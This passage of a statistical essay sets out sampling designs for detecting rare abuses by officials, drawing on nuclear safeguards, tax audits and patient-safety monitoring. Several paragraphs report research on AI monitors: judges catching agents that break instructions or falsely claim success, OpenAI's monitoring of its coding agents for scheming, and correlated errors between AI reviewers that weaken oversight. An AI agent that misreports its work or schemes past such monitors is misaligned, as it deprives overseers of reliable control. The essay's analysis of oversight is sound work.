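| 1,000 | 20 on average | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 50 on average | 9% | 1,000 | 100% |

The zeros occur because a random sample of 1,000 almost never contains enough records from the subgroup for a certification. If the subgroup's error rate were exactly 10 percent, ten records would contain no error 35 percent of the time, so ten clean records are weak evidence that the rate is lower. After the correction for six tests, even the first certification requires about 46 records from the subgroup with no errors.

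Power here means the chance of certifying a group that is sound. The tolerated rate of 10 percent is far above any rate that matters for deliberate abuse, but the result is directly relevant to audits that report one overall rate and let readers assume it holds for everyone. Mahato and Dhungana state that their guarantee does not cover subgroups that researchers did not register in advance.

They also point out that stratification takes extra work, because someone has to find the members of the subgroup. Obtaining 500 of them at a prevalence of 2 percent may mean screening about 25,000 records. The enforcement authority's group is rarer still. If auditors had to open files to learn whom they concerned, they would have to screen about 300,000 to collect 1,500 from the group. A usable list is important because it lets auditors match names by computer, which avoids most of this work.

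### Starting from the harm

Nuclear inspectors start with the harm they want to prevent and work out how many items they need to check, rather than starting with a budget and dividing it as in the designs so far. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its unit of harm is the significant quantity, roughly the smallest amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, according to the agency's current glossary.

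The agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), derives the sample size in a few steps. Inspectors compare the contents of randomly chosen items with the operator's records. A state that wants to avoid detection will falsify as few items as possible, so it will empty each one completely. If each item holds x kilograms and the significant quantity is M, it has to falsify d = M/x items, rounded up. The rest of the calculation is the one for k abuses among N decisions, with d in place of k. If b is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, the sample size is

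n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

A store might hold 200 items, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter needs four of them to collect 8 kg, so d is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of missing the diversion, the number of items to inspect, n, is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 after rounding up. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, as 87 would be enough. The manual also gives a more exact version, which Aslam and his co-authors also use for election recounts.

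In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr describe the agency's measure of performance as the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to make up a significant quantity. The calculation does not use an error rate.

The design also determines how inspectors divide their effort among strata. They group physically and chemically similar items, which hold similar amounts of material and suit the same instruments, and apply the formula to each stratum separately. The manual gives the example of a uranium fuel plant with a goal amount of 1,500 kg and b at 5 percent. One stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg. Their samples are almost equal, at 470 and 475 items, because the two strata hold almost the same amount of uranium. A third stratum, with 2,770 items of less than half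 a kilogram, needs only three checks. When d is large and b is 5 percent, inspectors check a share of about 3/d of the items, so the share rises in proportion to the harm that one item could do.

A diverter could take part of the material from each stratum, which makes detection in any one of them less likely, but the overall chance of detection stays about the same. If b is 10 percent and the diverter takes half from each of two strata, the chance of escaping in each is √0.1, or about 32 percent, and the chance of escaping in both is again 10 percent. In the manual's three examples of spreading 1,500 kg over the fuel plant's seven strata, the diverter escapes between 4.3 and 4.9 percent of the time. A separate game-theory calculation, in which the inspector minimises the diverter's best chance of escape, gives nearly the same samples.

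Inspectors also want a precise estimate of the total difference between the operator's measurements and their own. For this, the IAEA uses the same principle as Neyman allocation, and in each stratum it plans for the larger number of precise measurements that its calculations require. The enforcement authority could apply the same rule by reading 1,500 files from the group to detect abuse and 1,990 from everyone else to estimate the error rate, a total of 3,490.

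### Taking a little from many items

A diverter can also take a small amount from each of many items, hoping that a quick check will miss it. Inspectors therefore distinguish gross defects, where all or most of the material is gone, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a little is missing. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) assigns numbers to these categories for used reactor fuel stored under water. In its main example, each fuel assembly has 96 pins and contains 2 kg of plutonium.

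| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified to collect 8 kg | Instruments that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (all) | 4 | Simple viewer, digital camera, gamma-ray scanner |
| 48 | 8 | Digital camera, gamma-ray scanner |
| 29 | 14 | Digital camera, gamma-ray scanner |
| 10 | 39 | Gamma-ray scanner |
| 1 | 384 | Gamma-ray scanner |

The viewer takes an experienced inspector three seconds per assembly, the camera about a minute, and the scanner seven minutes including placement. If a thief takes fewer pins from each assembly, inspectors need a better instrument but fewer checks, because more assemblies are affected. The hardest case for the scanner is therefore a theft just too small for the camera to notice, 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. In a pond with 2,500 assemblies, inspectors need 172 checks with the viewer, 543 with the camera and 379 with the scanner to have a 90 percent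 chance of detecting the theft in any row of the table. These checks take an experienced inspector 53 hours and an inexperienced one 62, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. A 50 percent chance of detection requires 17 to 21 hours.

Reading everything quickly is a poor substitute, as another of their examples shows. Inspectors look at all 2,000 assemblies in a pond, 1,980 with the simple viewer and 20 with the scanner. The inspectors have about a 3 percent chance of detecting the diversion, because a diverter who leaves one pin in each assembly defeats the viewer.

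Auditors can read the file on a decision quickly or at length. To detect small harms spread over many files, such as a few weeks' delay for every permit that a critic's supporters request, they need to read at length, but they need to read fewer files.

### When items are unequal

The formula assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this is generally untrue to some extent and derive adjusted sample sizes. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treat each item's mass as random and assume the diverter empties as few items as possible, so the number of falsified items also varies.

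Suppose the 200 plutonium items average 2 kg, but two of them hold 4 kg each. The diverter can collect 8 kg from those two alone, and the planned 88 checks would find at least one of them only 69 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent. Restoring 90 percent with a plain random sample would take about 137 checks. Putting the two heavy items in their own stratum and checking both would take fewer checks overall.

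Auditors of decisions would make the same mistake if they based d on the average harm per decision when a few decisions can do far more harm. Those few belong in a separate stratum.

Simulations have also tested the assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) used typical IAEA inspection data and found that the effectiveness of checks for partial defects becomes considerably more complex when the amounts differ. In one example from Krieger and colleagues, taking unequal amounts did not help the diverter. A plan designed for a 50 percent chance of detection achieved at least 85 percent because the diverter had falsified 31 assemblies. They leave open whether this holds in general.

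A diverter who splits a theft between strata can also escape detection more often than the simple formula suggests, because a diverter cannot falsify a fraction of an item and instruments differ between strata. Krieger and colleagues found that when a pond held two types of fuel, each with a plan designed for 90 percent detection, taking 2 kg of one type and 6 kg of the other reduced detection to 88 percent. Fourteen more measurements restored 90 percent detection for every split in whole kilograms.

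*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, analysed a made-up but realistic enrichment plant where the loss was similar, about two percentage points. Their figures imply a detection probability of about 13 percent for the diverter's best theft from a single stratum, the natural uranium. The diverter reduced that probability to 11 percent by taking about 80 percent of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. A campaign against a newspaper could exploit the same weakness by freezing the editor's account and then using fines, which are in a lightly sampled stratum, against the staff.

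### When one abuse is already too many

The safeguards design depends on the size of the significant quantity, which is a matter of judgement. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, says that an advisory group proposed the agency's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If 1 kg of plutonium were enough for a weapon, a diverter would need only one 2 kg item, so d would be 1.

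With d = 1, the formula becomes n = N(1 − b), the same rule as for a single abuse. The inspectors would then have to check 180 of the 200 items, instead of 88, for a 90 percent chance of detection.

Targeted abuse usually belongs in this category. A gram of plutonium is harmless until someone adds it to several thousand others, but one wrongful detention is already a grave harm to the person detained. For the enforcement authority, the formula gives these sample sizes for a 95 percent detection probability, assuming that reviewers recognise every abuse they read:

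| Number of abuses the audit must be able to detect (d) | Reviews in the group of 5,000 | Reviews among the other 995,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 945,250 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 257,600 |
| 100 | 150 | 29,400 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 2,980 |

The authority could plan to detect even a single abuse in the group. That would mean reviewing 4,750 of the 5,000 files, so it might as well review them all and avoid having to justify leaving out 250. For everyone outside the group, a budget of a few thousand reviews means setting d at about 1,000. Both parts together would take 7,730 reviews, the work of just under four auditors.

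Writing the plan down this way shows a choice that an overall error rate would hide. Under the plan, even one abuse of a listed person is intolerable, but the audit is designed to detect abuse of other people only when there are about a thousand cases. If there were ten, it would miss all of them 97 percent of the time.

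## Choosing cases by risk score

Under risk-weighted sampling, a decision's chance of review rises with its risk score, a number meant to show how likely the decision is to be wrong, whereas stratified sampling gives every file in a group the same chance. A risk score can pick out victims who would not appear on any list of journalists or judges. For example, an official's decision to freeze a former spouse's account might score highly if the official opened the case without a referral and approved it within minutes.

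The procedure starts with a program that scores every decision, using a list of warning signs, a statistical model trained on earlier audits, or an AI model that reads the file. The program then turns the scores into inclusion probabilities that add up to the number of files auditors can read. In the simplest version,

inclusion probability = n × (the decision's score) / (the sum of all scores)

with a ceiling of 100 percent. Next, the program draws files at random with those probabilities and reviewers read them. Finally, analysts correct the results for the unequal chances. With the enforcement authority's 2,000 readings and an average score of 1, a decision with a score of 50 has a 10 percent chance of review, and one with a score of 0.25 has a chance of 0.05 percent, or 0.0005.

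### A few abuses among thousands of false alarms

The simplest risk score has only two values, flagged and not flagged. Suppose a screen flags 90 percent of abuses and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper decisions. On average it catches nine of the authority's ten abuses, but it also flags about 10,000 proper decisions, so a disciplinary board that treated every flag as proof of guilt would be wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time. This happens because the base rate, the share of abuses in the population before screening, is only 1 in 100,000.

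The screen is very useful, however, for choosing what to read. If auditors spend all 2,000 readings on flagged files, they read about a fifth of them. Each abuse has a 90 percent chance of being flagged and, if flagged, a 20 percent chance of being read, or 18 percent overall. The chance of missing all ten is 0.82^10, or 14 percent, so the auditors have about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one abuse, compared with 2 percent for a plain random sample of the same size. If reviewers recognise only half of the abuses they read, the chance falls to 61 percent.

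Abusers who know what the screen looks for can make their files look ordinary, for example by adding a referral and waiting a week before approving the freeze. If the screen then flags only 10 percent of abuses, each has a 2 percent chance of review, and the chance of finding at least one of ten falls to about 18 percent. The chance is lower if one official commits all ten in the same way, because the screen will tend to flag all of them or none. If it always does so, the chance is about 9 percent.

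False alarms matter as much as misses. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses by reading 2,000 flagged files.

| Share of abuses the screen flags | 0.1% of other decisions flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | nearly 100% | 86% | 31% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 65% | 18% |
| 10% | 65% | 18% | 4% |

When the screen flags more cases than auditors can read, it multiplies each abuse's chance of review by the share of abuses it flags divided by the share of other decisions it flags (the false alarm rate). If it flags 90 percent of abuses and 1 percent of other decisions, this ratio is 90, which raises the chance of review from 0.2 to 18 percent. Halving the false alarm rate therefore helps as much as doubling the share of abuses flagged. If the ratio falls to 1, the screen is no better than a random draw. Abusers whose files look more ordinary than the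 average honest file are less likely to be reviewed with the screen than without it.

### Finding abuses and counting them

As with a heavily sampled group, auditors have to weight the results of a risk-weighted sample before they can estimate a total. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard method in 1952. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each reviewed case by one over its inclusion probability:

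estimated number of abuses = sum of y_i / p_i over all reviewed cases

Here y_i is 1 if case i is an abuse and 0 if it is not, and p_i is the case's inclusion probability, meaning its chance of being reviewed. A reviewed abuse that had a 10 percent chance of review counts as ten. The estimate is right on average because each abuse adds 1/p_i with probability p_i, which averages 1. This holds only if every case had some chance of review.

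If a file has an inclusion probability of 0.0005, an abuse found in it counts as 2,000 abuses in the estimate. In 1,999 audits out of 2,000, the reviewers do not draw that file, and the estimate leaves the abuse out. In the remaining audit, the estimate is 2,000 or more, although the authority has only ten abuses.

Auditors can reduce this problem by reading more low-scored files, but then they find fewer abuses. The table shows what happens when they divide 2,000 readings between flagged and unflagged files. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated number of abuses, assuming there are actually ten and the screen has flagged either nine or one of them.

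| Readings (flagged / unflagged) | Chance of finding an abuse, screen catches 90% | Typical error, nine flagged | Chance of finding an abuse, screen catches 10% | Typical error, one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 0 | 86% | no valid estimate | 18% | no valid estimate |
| 1,500 / 500 | 77% | 45 | 14% | 133 |
| 460 / 1,540 | 35% | 29 | 6% | 76 |
| Plain random sample | 2% | 71 | 2% | 71 |

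Auditors who want to find abuses should read only flagged files. If they want to count abuses and the screen works well, they should spend more than three quarters of their readings on unflagged files, because most of the error comes from the one abuse the screen missed. Even then, the typical error is almost three times the true number, so none of these designs can count ten abuses. If the screen works badly, risk-weighted sampling gives a worse count than a plain random sample.

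### Using scores to estimate misstated money

Financial auditors commonly draw items in proportion to their reported dollar value, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). They treat that value as the most an item's error can be, as the Stringer bound does. Good scores make the estimate of the total error more precise. Suppose three invoices contain errors of $10, $30 and $60, and an auditor draws one of them with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent. The error divided by the probability is $100 whichever invoice is drawn, so a single reading gives the exact total. Auditors don't know the errors in advance, but the more nearly proportional the scores are to the errors, the fewer readings they need.

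*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for auditors who have an AI system of unknown accuracy. The auditors want to estimate the misstated share of a company's money to a chosen precision and confidence, with as few manual checks as possible. They update a confidence interval after checking each transaction and stop when it is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow this, because auditors who look at the interval after every check have many chances to stop when it is misleading.

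Their intervals come from an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the misstated share. If a value is the true one, the bets against it are fair, so the chance that they ever multiply the gambler's starting stake by 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor rules out each value for which the stake has grown that much. The remaining values form an interval with at least 95 percent confidence, whenever the auditor stops.

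In simulations, drawing transactions in proportion to their value required the auditor to read far fewer of them than drawing each with the same chance. With equal chances, the auditor had to read every transaction unless the method also used that ceiling. Taking into account scores within 10 percent of the true misstatement when drawing transactions reduced the work further.

If items are drawn by risk score, a misstated item with a score near zero will almost never be drawn. Shekhar and colleagues offer a safer version that draws items by value alone and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. If the sampled items have higher scores than the average item, their errors are probably higher too, and the method corrects for this. The size of the correction depends on how well scores have matched errors so far, so a useless score soon has little effect. Better scores reduced the number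 of items that had to be audited, both in simulations and in a test on house sales with artificial errors.

This solves the problem when the total has a known maximum. It helps the enforcement authority much less, because no reported value limits the harm its decisions can do. The simulated audits stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. In a count of the authority's decisions, an interval that wide would span 50,000 cases.

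Other methods start from an AI model's prediction for every case and use human verdicts to correct the predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, have humans read more of the cases where the model is uncertain. An auditor estimating the number of wrong decisions learns more from a file the model rates as 50 percent likely to be wrong than from one it rates as 95 percent likely, although the 95 percent file is the better choice for finding a wrong decision. The method's confidence intervals remain valid even if the model is poor, but they may be wide. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces the widest intervals to extreme sampling probabilities, the same problem as the abuse that counts as 2,000. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the sampling rule from data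 but allow only smooth rules, so that noisy scores do less damage.

### Recovering tax and estimating evasion

The IRS has traditionally run random audits to estimate evasion and separate, risk-based audits to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. It treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population with known results. Each year a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later.

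Adaptive Bin Sampling sorts tax returns into bins by predicted under-reporting. It draws a bin at random, favouring those with higher average risk, then picks a return at random from that bin. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns. Every return has a known chance of selection, which the Horvitz-Thompson estimator requires.

| How the program chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the evasion estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
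|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Bins, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing only the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave a badly biased estimate, because the model used to estimate ordinary taxpayers' honesty had been trained mostly on suspicious ones. The bins almost removed the bias and reduced revenue by only 5 to 7 percent, but their estimates varied widely. Combining bias and spread, the typical error was about 25 percent for the steadier bin version and 10 percent for the highest predictions with a random share.

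Henderson and colleagues still prefer the bins for public agencies, which often have to publish unbiased figures. There is also a practical reason to prefer them, since an agency in the middle of an audit could not tell whether its model was off by 6 percent or by 60. The experiment could measure the bias because every answer was known. It counts as honest reporting any evasion that the random audits missed, such as hidden offshore accounts.

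The IRS has since adopted its own compromise between random and targeted selection. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS conducted 4,000 research audits for tax year 2021. It chose 1,500 returns at random from groups that an AI model had helped to sort, so that every return had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they had a high predicted tax change. Between 2007 and 2014, the IRS had selected at least 12,500 returns a year for research audits, and officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain.

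### Scores that repeat old blind spots

A model trained on past audits learns what reviewers found, which may differ from what officials did. Suppose officials abuse account freezes and permit refusals equally often, but reviewers have only recognised the abusive freezes. The model gives freezes high scores, so reviewers read more of them and find more abuse there. Permit refusals then look safe in the next year's training data.

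In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) suggests that if an issue consistently yields no extra tax, the IRS should stop its model from recommending it. That would spare honest taxpayers an audit, but an issue can also yield nothing because examiners do not know where to look, so the model could stop recommending issues where they are missing unpaid tax. TIGTA also proposes learning from productive issues that examiners added themselves, which would correct some of the model's omissions but none that the examiners share.

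The IRS's newer models learn from current tax returns rather than past audit findings. They learn how the lines of a return usually relate to one another and flag returns that depart from those patterns. This can reveal new kinds of evasion but will miss evasion that looks normal. In a pilot on individual returns, one such model raised the tax assessed per hour of audit work, but it also raised the share of audits that found nothing. TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether its AI models improved on earlier methods.

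Scores also go out of date. GAO found that some scores in an IRS selection program had not changed since 2001, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. Keeping them current takes staff, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group responsible for much of this work lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

The usual remedy is to spend part of the budget on files drawn at random. In the IRS experiment, spending 10 percent of the budget this way cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 percent. If the authority's auditors set aside 200 of their 2,000 readings for random files, their chance of finding one of the ten abuses with the good screen would fall only from 86 to 83 percent. If 1 percent of decisions contained a type of error that the model had never learned, the auditors would have an 87 percent chance of finding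 at least one example in the 200 random files, which they could add to the training data.

This works because the unknown error is common. Nearly half of the random tax audits in the IRS experiment found something. If the blind spot contains only the authority's ten abuses, 200 random readings have a 0.2 percent chance of finding one. The model needs examples of rare abuse from outside the audit, such as upheld complaints, court rulings and reports from colleagues. Auditors can also write fake abusive files and check whether the model flags them, although they can only imitate tricks they have thought of.

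### AI reviewers that read every decision

An AI model can read the file for every decision on the list and pass the suspicious ones to people. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of AI models that check warnings about faulty software, found that one method using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 14.8 seconds and cost $0.12 per warning. At that price, reading the authority's million decisions would cost $120,000. The same work would take 500 people a year if each read ten files a day.

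*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a similar comparison for scoring recorded conversations with voice assistants. By a rough internal estimate, three human raters need about 35 hours to score 100 sessions, while two AI judges cost a few dollars. Under the paper's plan, people still provide a tenth of the routine scores and all scores on two disputed criteria.

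Accuracy is the greater problem, because most published tests involve failures that are thousands of times as common as the authority's abuses. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways of detecting AI agents that break their instructions. An AI judge caught 95.4 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless runs. Violations occurred in 8.1 percent of runs, and 60 percent of the judge's alerts were correct. At the authority's base rate, the same judge would flag about 56,000 decisions, of which about one in 5,900 would be an abuse.

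In other tests, results depended heavily on the tool. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluated tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2 percent of references were fake, only about 16 percent of the best tool's flags would be correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for AI agents that reported success on tasks they had not completed. When each method could flag 10 percent of the runs, a simple statistical detector caught 72 percent of the false reports. The strongest AI judge, which used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13 percent, hardly more than the 10 percent expected from random flagging.

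The next table shows what these results would mean for the authority if each tool separated abuses from other decisions as well as it separated good from bad cases in its own test, and if people read 2,000 of the flagged files.

| Tool | Abuses flagged for every other decision flagged, as a ratio of rates | Chance of finding at least one of ten abuses |
|---|---|---|
| *StepShield*, AI judge | 17 | 29% |
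| *Silent Failure*, statistical detector | 13 | 24% |
| *HALLMARK*, best tool | 9 | 17% |
| *Silent Failure*, AI judge | 1.3 | 3% |
| *StepShield*, fixed rules | 1.1 | 2% |

All of these fall well short of the hypothetical screen's 86 percent, mainly because they raise more false alarms. A second automated check could help. In the software study, methods that combined AI models with conventional program analysis removed 94 to 98 percent of false warnings while keeping most of the real ones. A check that did as well on the hypothetical screen's 10,000 false flags would leave 200 to 600, few enough for auditors to read them all. But those methods relied partly on program analysis, which can establish what code will do, and no comparable test exists for an official's motive.

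Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, because nobody reads the files that the AI reviewer passes as clean. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives an example from a search for relevant research papers. After people and AI models screened the records in four ways, a new run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept 13 records that all four had rejected. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but two might have belonged in the review. The usual measure of misses would have excluded both, since it counts only relevant papers that at least one method found.

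OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is a much larger example. According to AI News, the system read tens of millions of sessions over about five months and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers with a moderate alert. Many of these were deliberate tests. No session reached the highest alert level, which covers rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. People can easily read 1,000 alerts, so false alarms are not a problem here. LLMBase reports that the monitor missed none of the cases that employees had reported themselves. But people had already noticed those cases, and a well-hidden one might escape both the employees and the monitor. If the monitor recognised only 10 percent of well-hidden cases, it would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none out of 28.

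An AI reviewer's accuracy can also change after auditors have measured it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how often users of an online platform see forbidden content. It samples posts by risk score, has an AI model label them and weights the results by inclusion probability. According to the paper, the labels can drift when the model, the content or the rules change, so people have to keep checking them.

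### Reviewers that resemble the system they review

If an AI system makes the authority's decisions, an abusive order takes effect only when the system accepts its pretext, so a reviewer sees only the abuses that the system failed to detect. A reviewer with similar weaknesses is likely to accept the same pretexts, and its sensitivity to these abuses may be far below its score on a general test.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33 percent. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others,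 it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models that are now old and questions with known answers, so they are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how large it is now.

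Adding a second AI reviewer therefore helps less than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of abuses. If their misses were independent, 1 percent of abuses would get past both. With a correlation of 0.77, about 8 percent would.

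The best way to combine two reviewers depends on how many flagged cases people can read. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows* suggests that keeping every case either reviewer flags may be worth the extra work when misses are very harmful. With a fixed budget of 2,000 human readings, however, this can lead to more misses. The table assumes that each reviewer flags 90 percent of abuses and 1 percent of other decisions.

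| Which files people may read | Chance of finding an abuse if errors are independent | If errors have a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by one AI reviewer | 86% | 86% |
| Those flagged by either of two | 65% | 80% |
| Those flagged by both | nearly 100% | 92% |

Reading every file that either reviewer flags catches more abuses in principle, but the extra false alarms use up the limited number of readings. Reading only the files that both flag removes many false alarms, but an abuser then needs to mislead only one reviewer. Neither rule catches an abuse whose pretext misleads both.

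For those cases, auditors need a reviewer who works differently, such as a person who telephones the bank or the account holder instead of reading the file. GAO describes an IRS pilot, with no AI reviewers, in which specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at returns with incomes above $30 million that the agency's usual research examiners were also assessing. The specialists generally identified different problems.

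## Following each official and each affected person over time

A reviewer can detect some abuses only by looking at several decisions together. An official who wants to ruin a newspaper editor might order a tax inspection, delay a permit and issue a series of small fines, each with a plausible reason. If each of the enforcement authority's ten targets receives 20 such decisions in a year, 200 of the million decisions are abusive, and a random sample of 2,000 has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one of them.

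That is far better than 2 percent, but the reviewer will almost certainly see the decision on its own, because the sample has less than a 1 percent chance of containing two decisions about the same target. If reviewers recognise only 2 percent of these decisions as abusive when they see them individually, the chance of finding any abuse is 0.8 percent.

### Reading a person's complete file

Auditors can instead sample people and read every decision the authority made about each of them. Suppose the million decisions concern 500,000 people, and a reviewer who reads a target's complete file recognises the pattern 80 percent of the time.

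| How auditors use about 2,000 readings | Chance of reaching at least one target | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 single decisions | 33% | 0.8% |
| Complete files of 1,000 random people | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 random decisions, plus the rest of each person's file | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Complete files of 100 of the 1,000 people with the most decisions | 65% | 57% |

Sampling people at random is much less likely to reach a target than sampling single decisions, because the 200 abusive decisions affect only ten people. It works better only if reviewers are more than 20 times as likely to recognise abuse in a person's full file as in a single decision.

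In the third design, auditors sample a decision and then trace it to the person. Someone with 20 decisions is 20 times as likely to be sampled as someone with one. The sampled files are therefore longer than average, and the table assumes four decisions per file.

In the last design, a computer first counts the decisions about each person. The table assumes that 1,000 people have about 20 decisions each and that all ten targets are among them. It also assumes that most of the 1,000 are businesses or repeat offenders whose files are long for legitimate reasons. Auditors can read only a tenth of these files.

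The designs based on long files don't help a victim whose account an official freezes only once. They also depend on matching records correctly. An abuser could spread the decisions across the editor and the editor's spouse, company and landlord, which would show up as four short files if the records weren't linked. Like lists of critics, the files are safer with a body outside the authority that deletes them after the review.

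Reading every decision by one official takes much more work. If 1,000 officials make 1,000 decisions each, 2,000 readings cover only two officials. To follow all 1,000, auditors have to count something instead of reading decisions.

### Adding up evidence after each case

Suppose officials normally freeze an account in 1 case out of 100. If one official committed all ten of the authority's abuses, each by freezing an account, that official's freezes would rise from about 10 a year to 20. The sequential probability ratio test checks after every case whether the official's record so far fits the normal rate or double that rate.

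The auditor starts at zero and adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the latest outcome at the doubled rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

- if the official froze an account, add ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69
- if not, add ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.01

An official with three freezes in the first 100 cases has a total of about 1.1, and one with a single freeze has a total of about −0.3. The test ends with an alarm if the total rises to an upper threshold, or with the official cleared if it falls to a lower one. For a 1 percent risk of error in each direction, the thresholds are about 4.6 and −4.6, because ln(0.99/0.01) is about 4.6.

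The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that, without such thresholds, testing accumulating data ten times can raise a nominal 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

A test that stops once it clears someone is poorly suited to continuous monitoring, because an honest official can turn abusive later. If the auditor kept adding to the total instead of stopping, five honest years would take it to about −16, and the official could then freeze accounts at double the normal rate for four years before the total returned to zero. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, which tests hospitals for doubled odds of a bad outcome, restarts the total each year.

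The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves the problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score for the latest case)

The chart has an upper threshold for raising an alarm but no lower threshold for clearing an official. Every honest official will therefore set off a false alarm eventually, and the auditor chooses how often this happens. The table assumes that each official handles 1,000 cases a year and that the chart is at zero when the abuse begins.

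| Alarm threshold | Average wait for an alarm after the rate doubles | Abusive freezes by then | False alarms a year among 1,000 honest officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 12 months | 10 | 26 |
| 6.9 | 19 months | 16 | 2.5 |
| 9.2 | 26 months | 22 | 0.25 |

Each step up in the threshold cuts false alarms by about 90 percent, but detection takes seven months longer and six more people become victims. No threshold helps if ten officials commit one abuse each. An increase from 10 freezes to 11 is so small that the total would still tend to fall.

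Officials also handle different kinds of cases. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, dealt with the same problem among surgeons, whose patients are not equally ill. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 1 percent risk adds 0.68 to the score, while the death of a patient with a 50 percent risk adds only 0.29. Someone has to estimate those risks, and an official who can influence the estimates can use them to hide bad results.

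### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades. A public inquiry counted 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, most of them older women. Each death looked natural on its own. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), Shipman altered medical records to make healthy patients appear to have been ill. A first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him.

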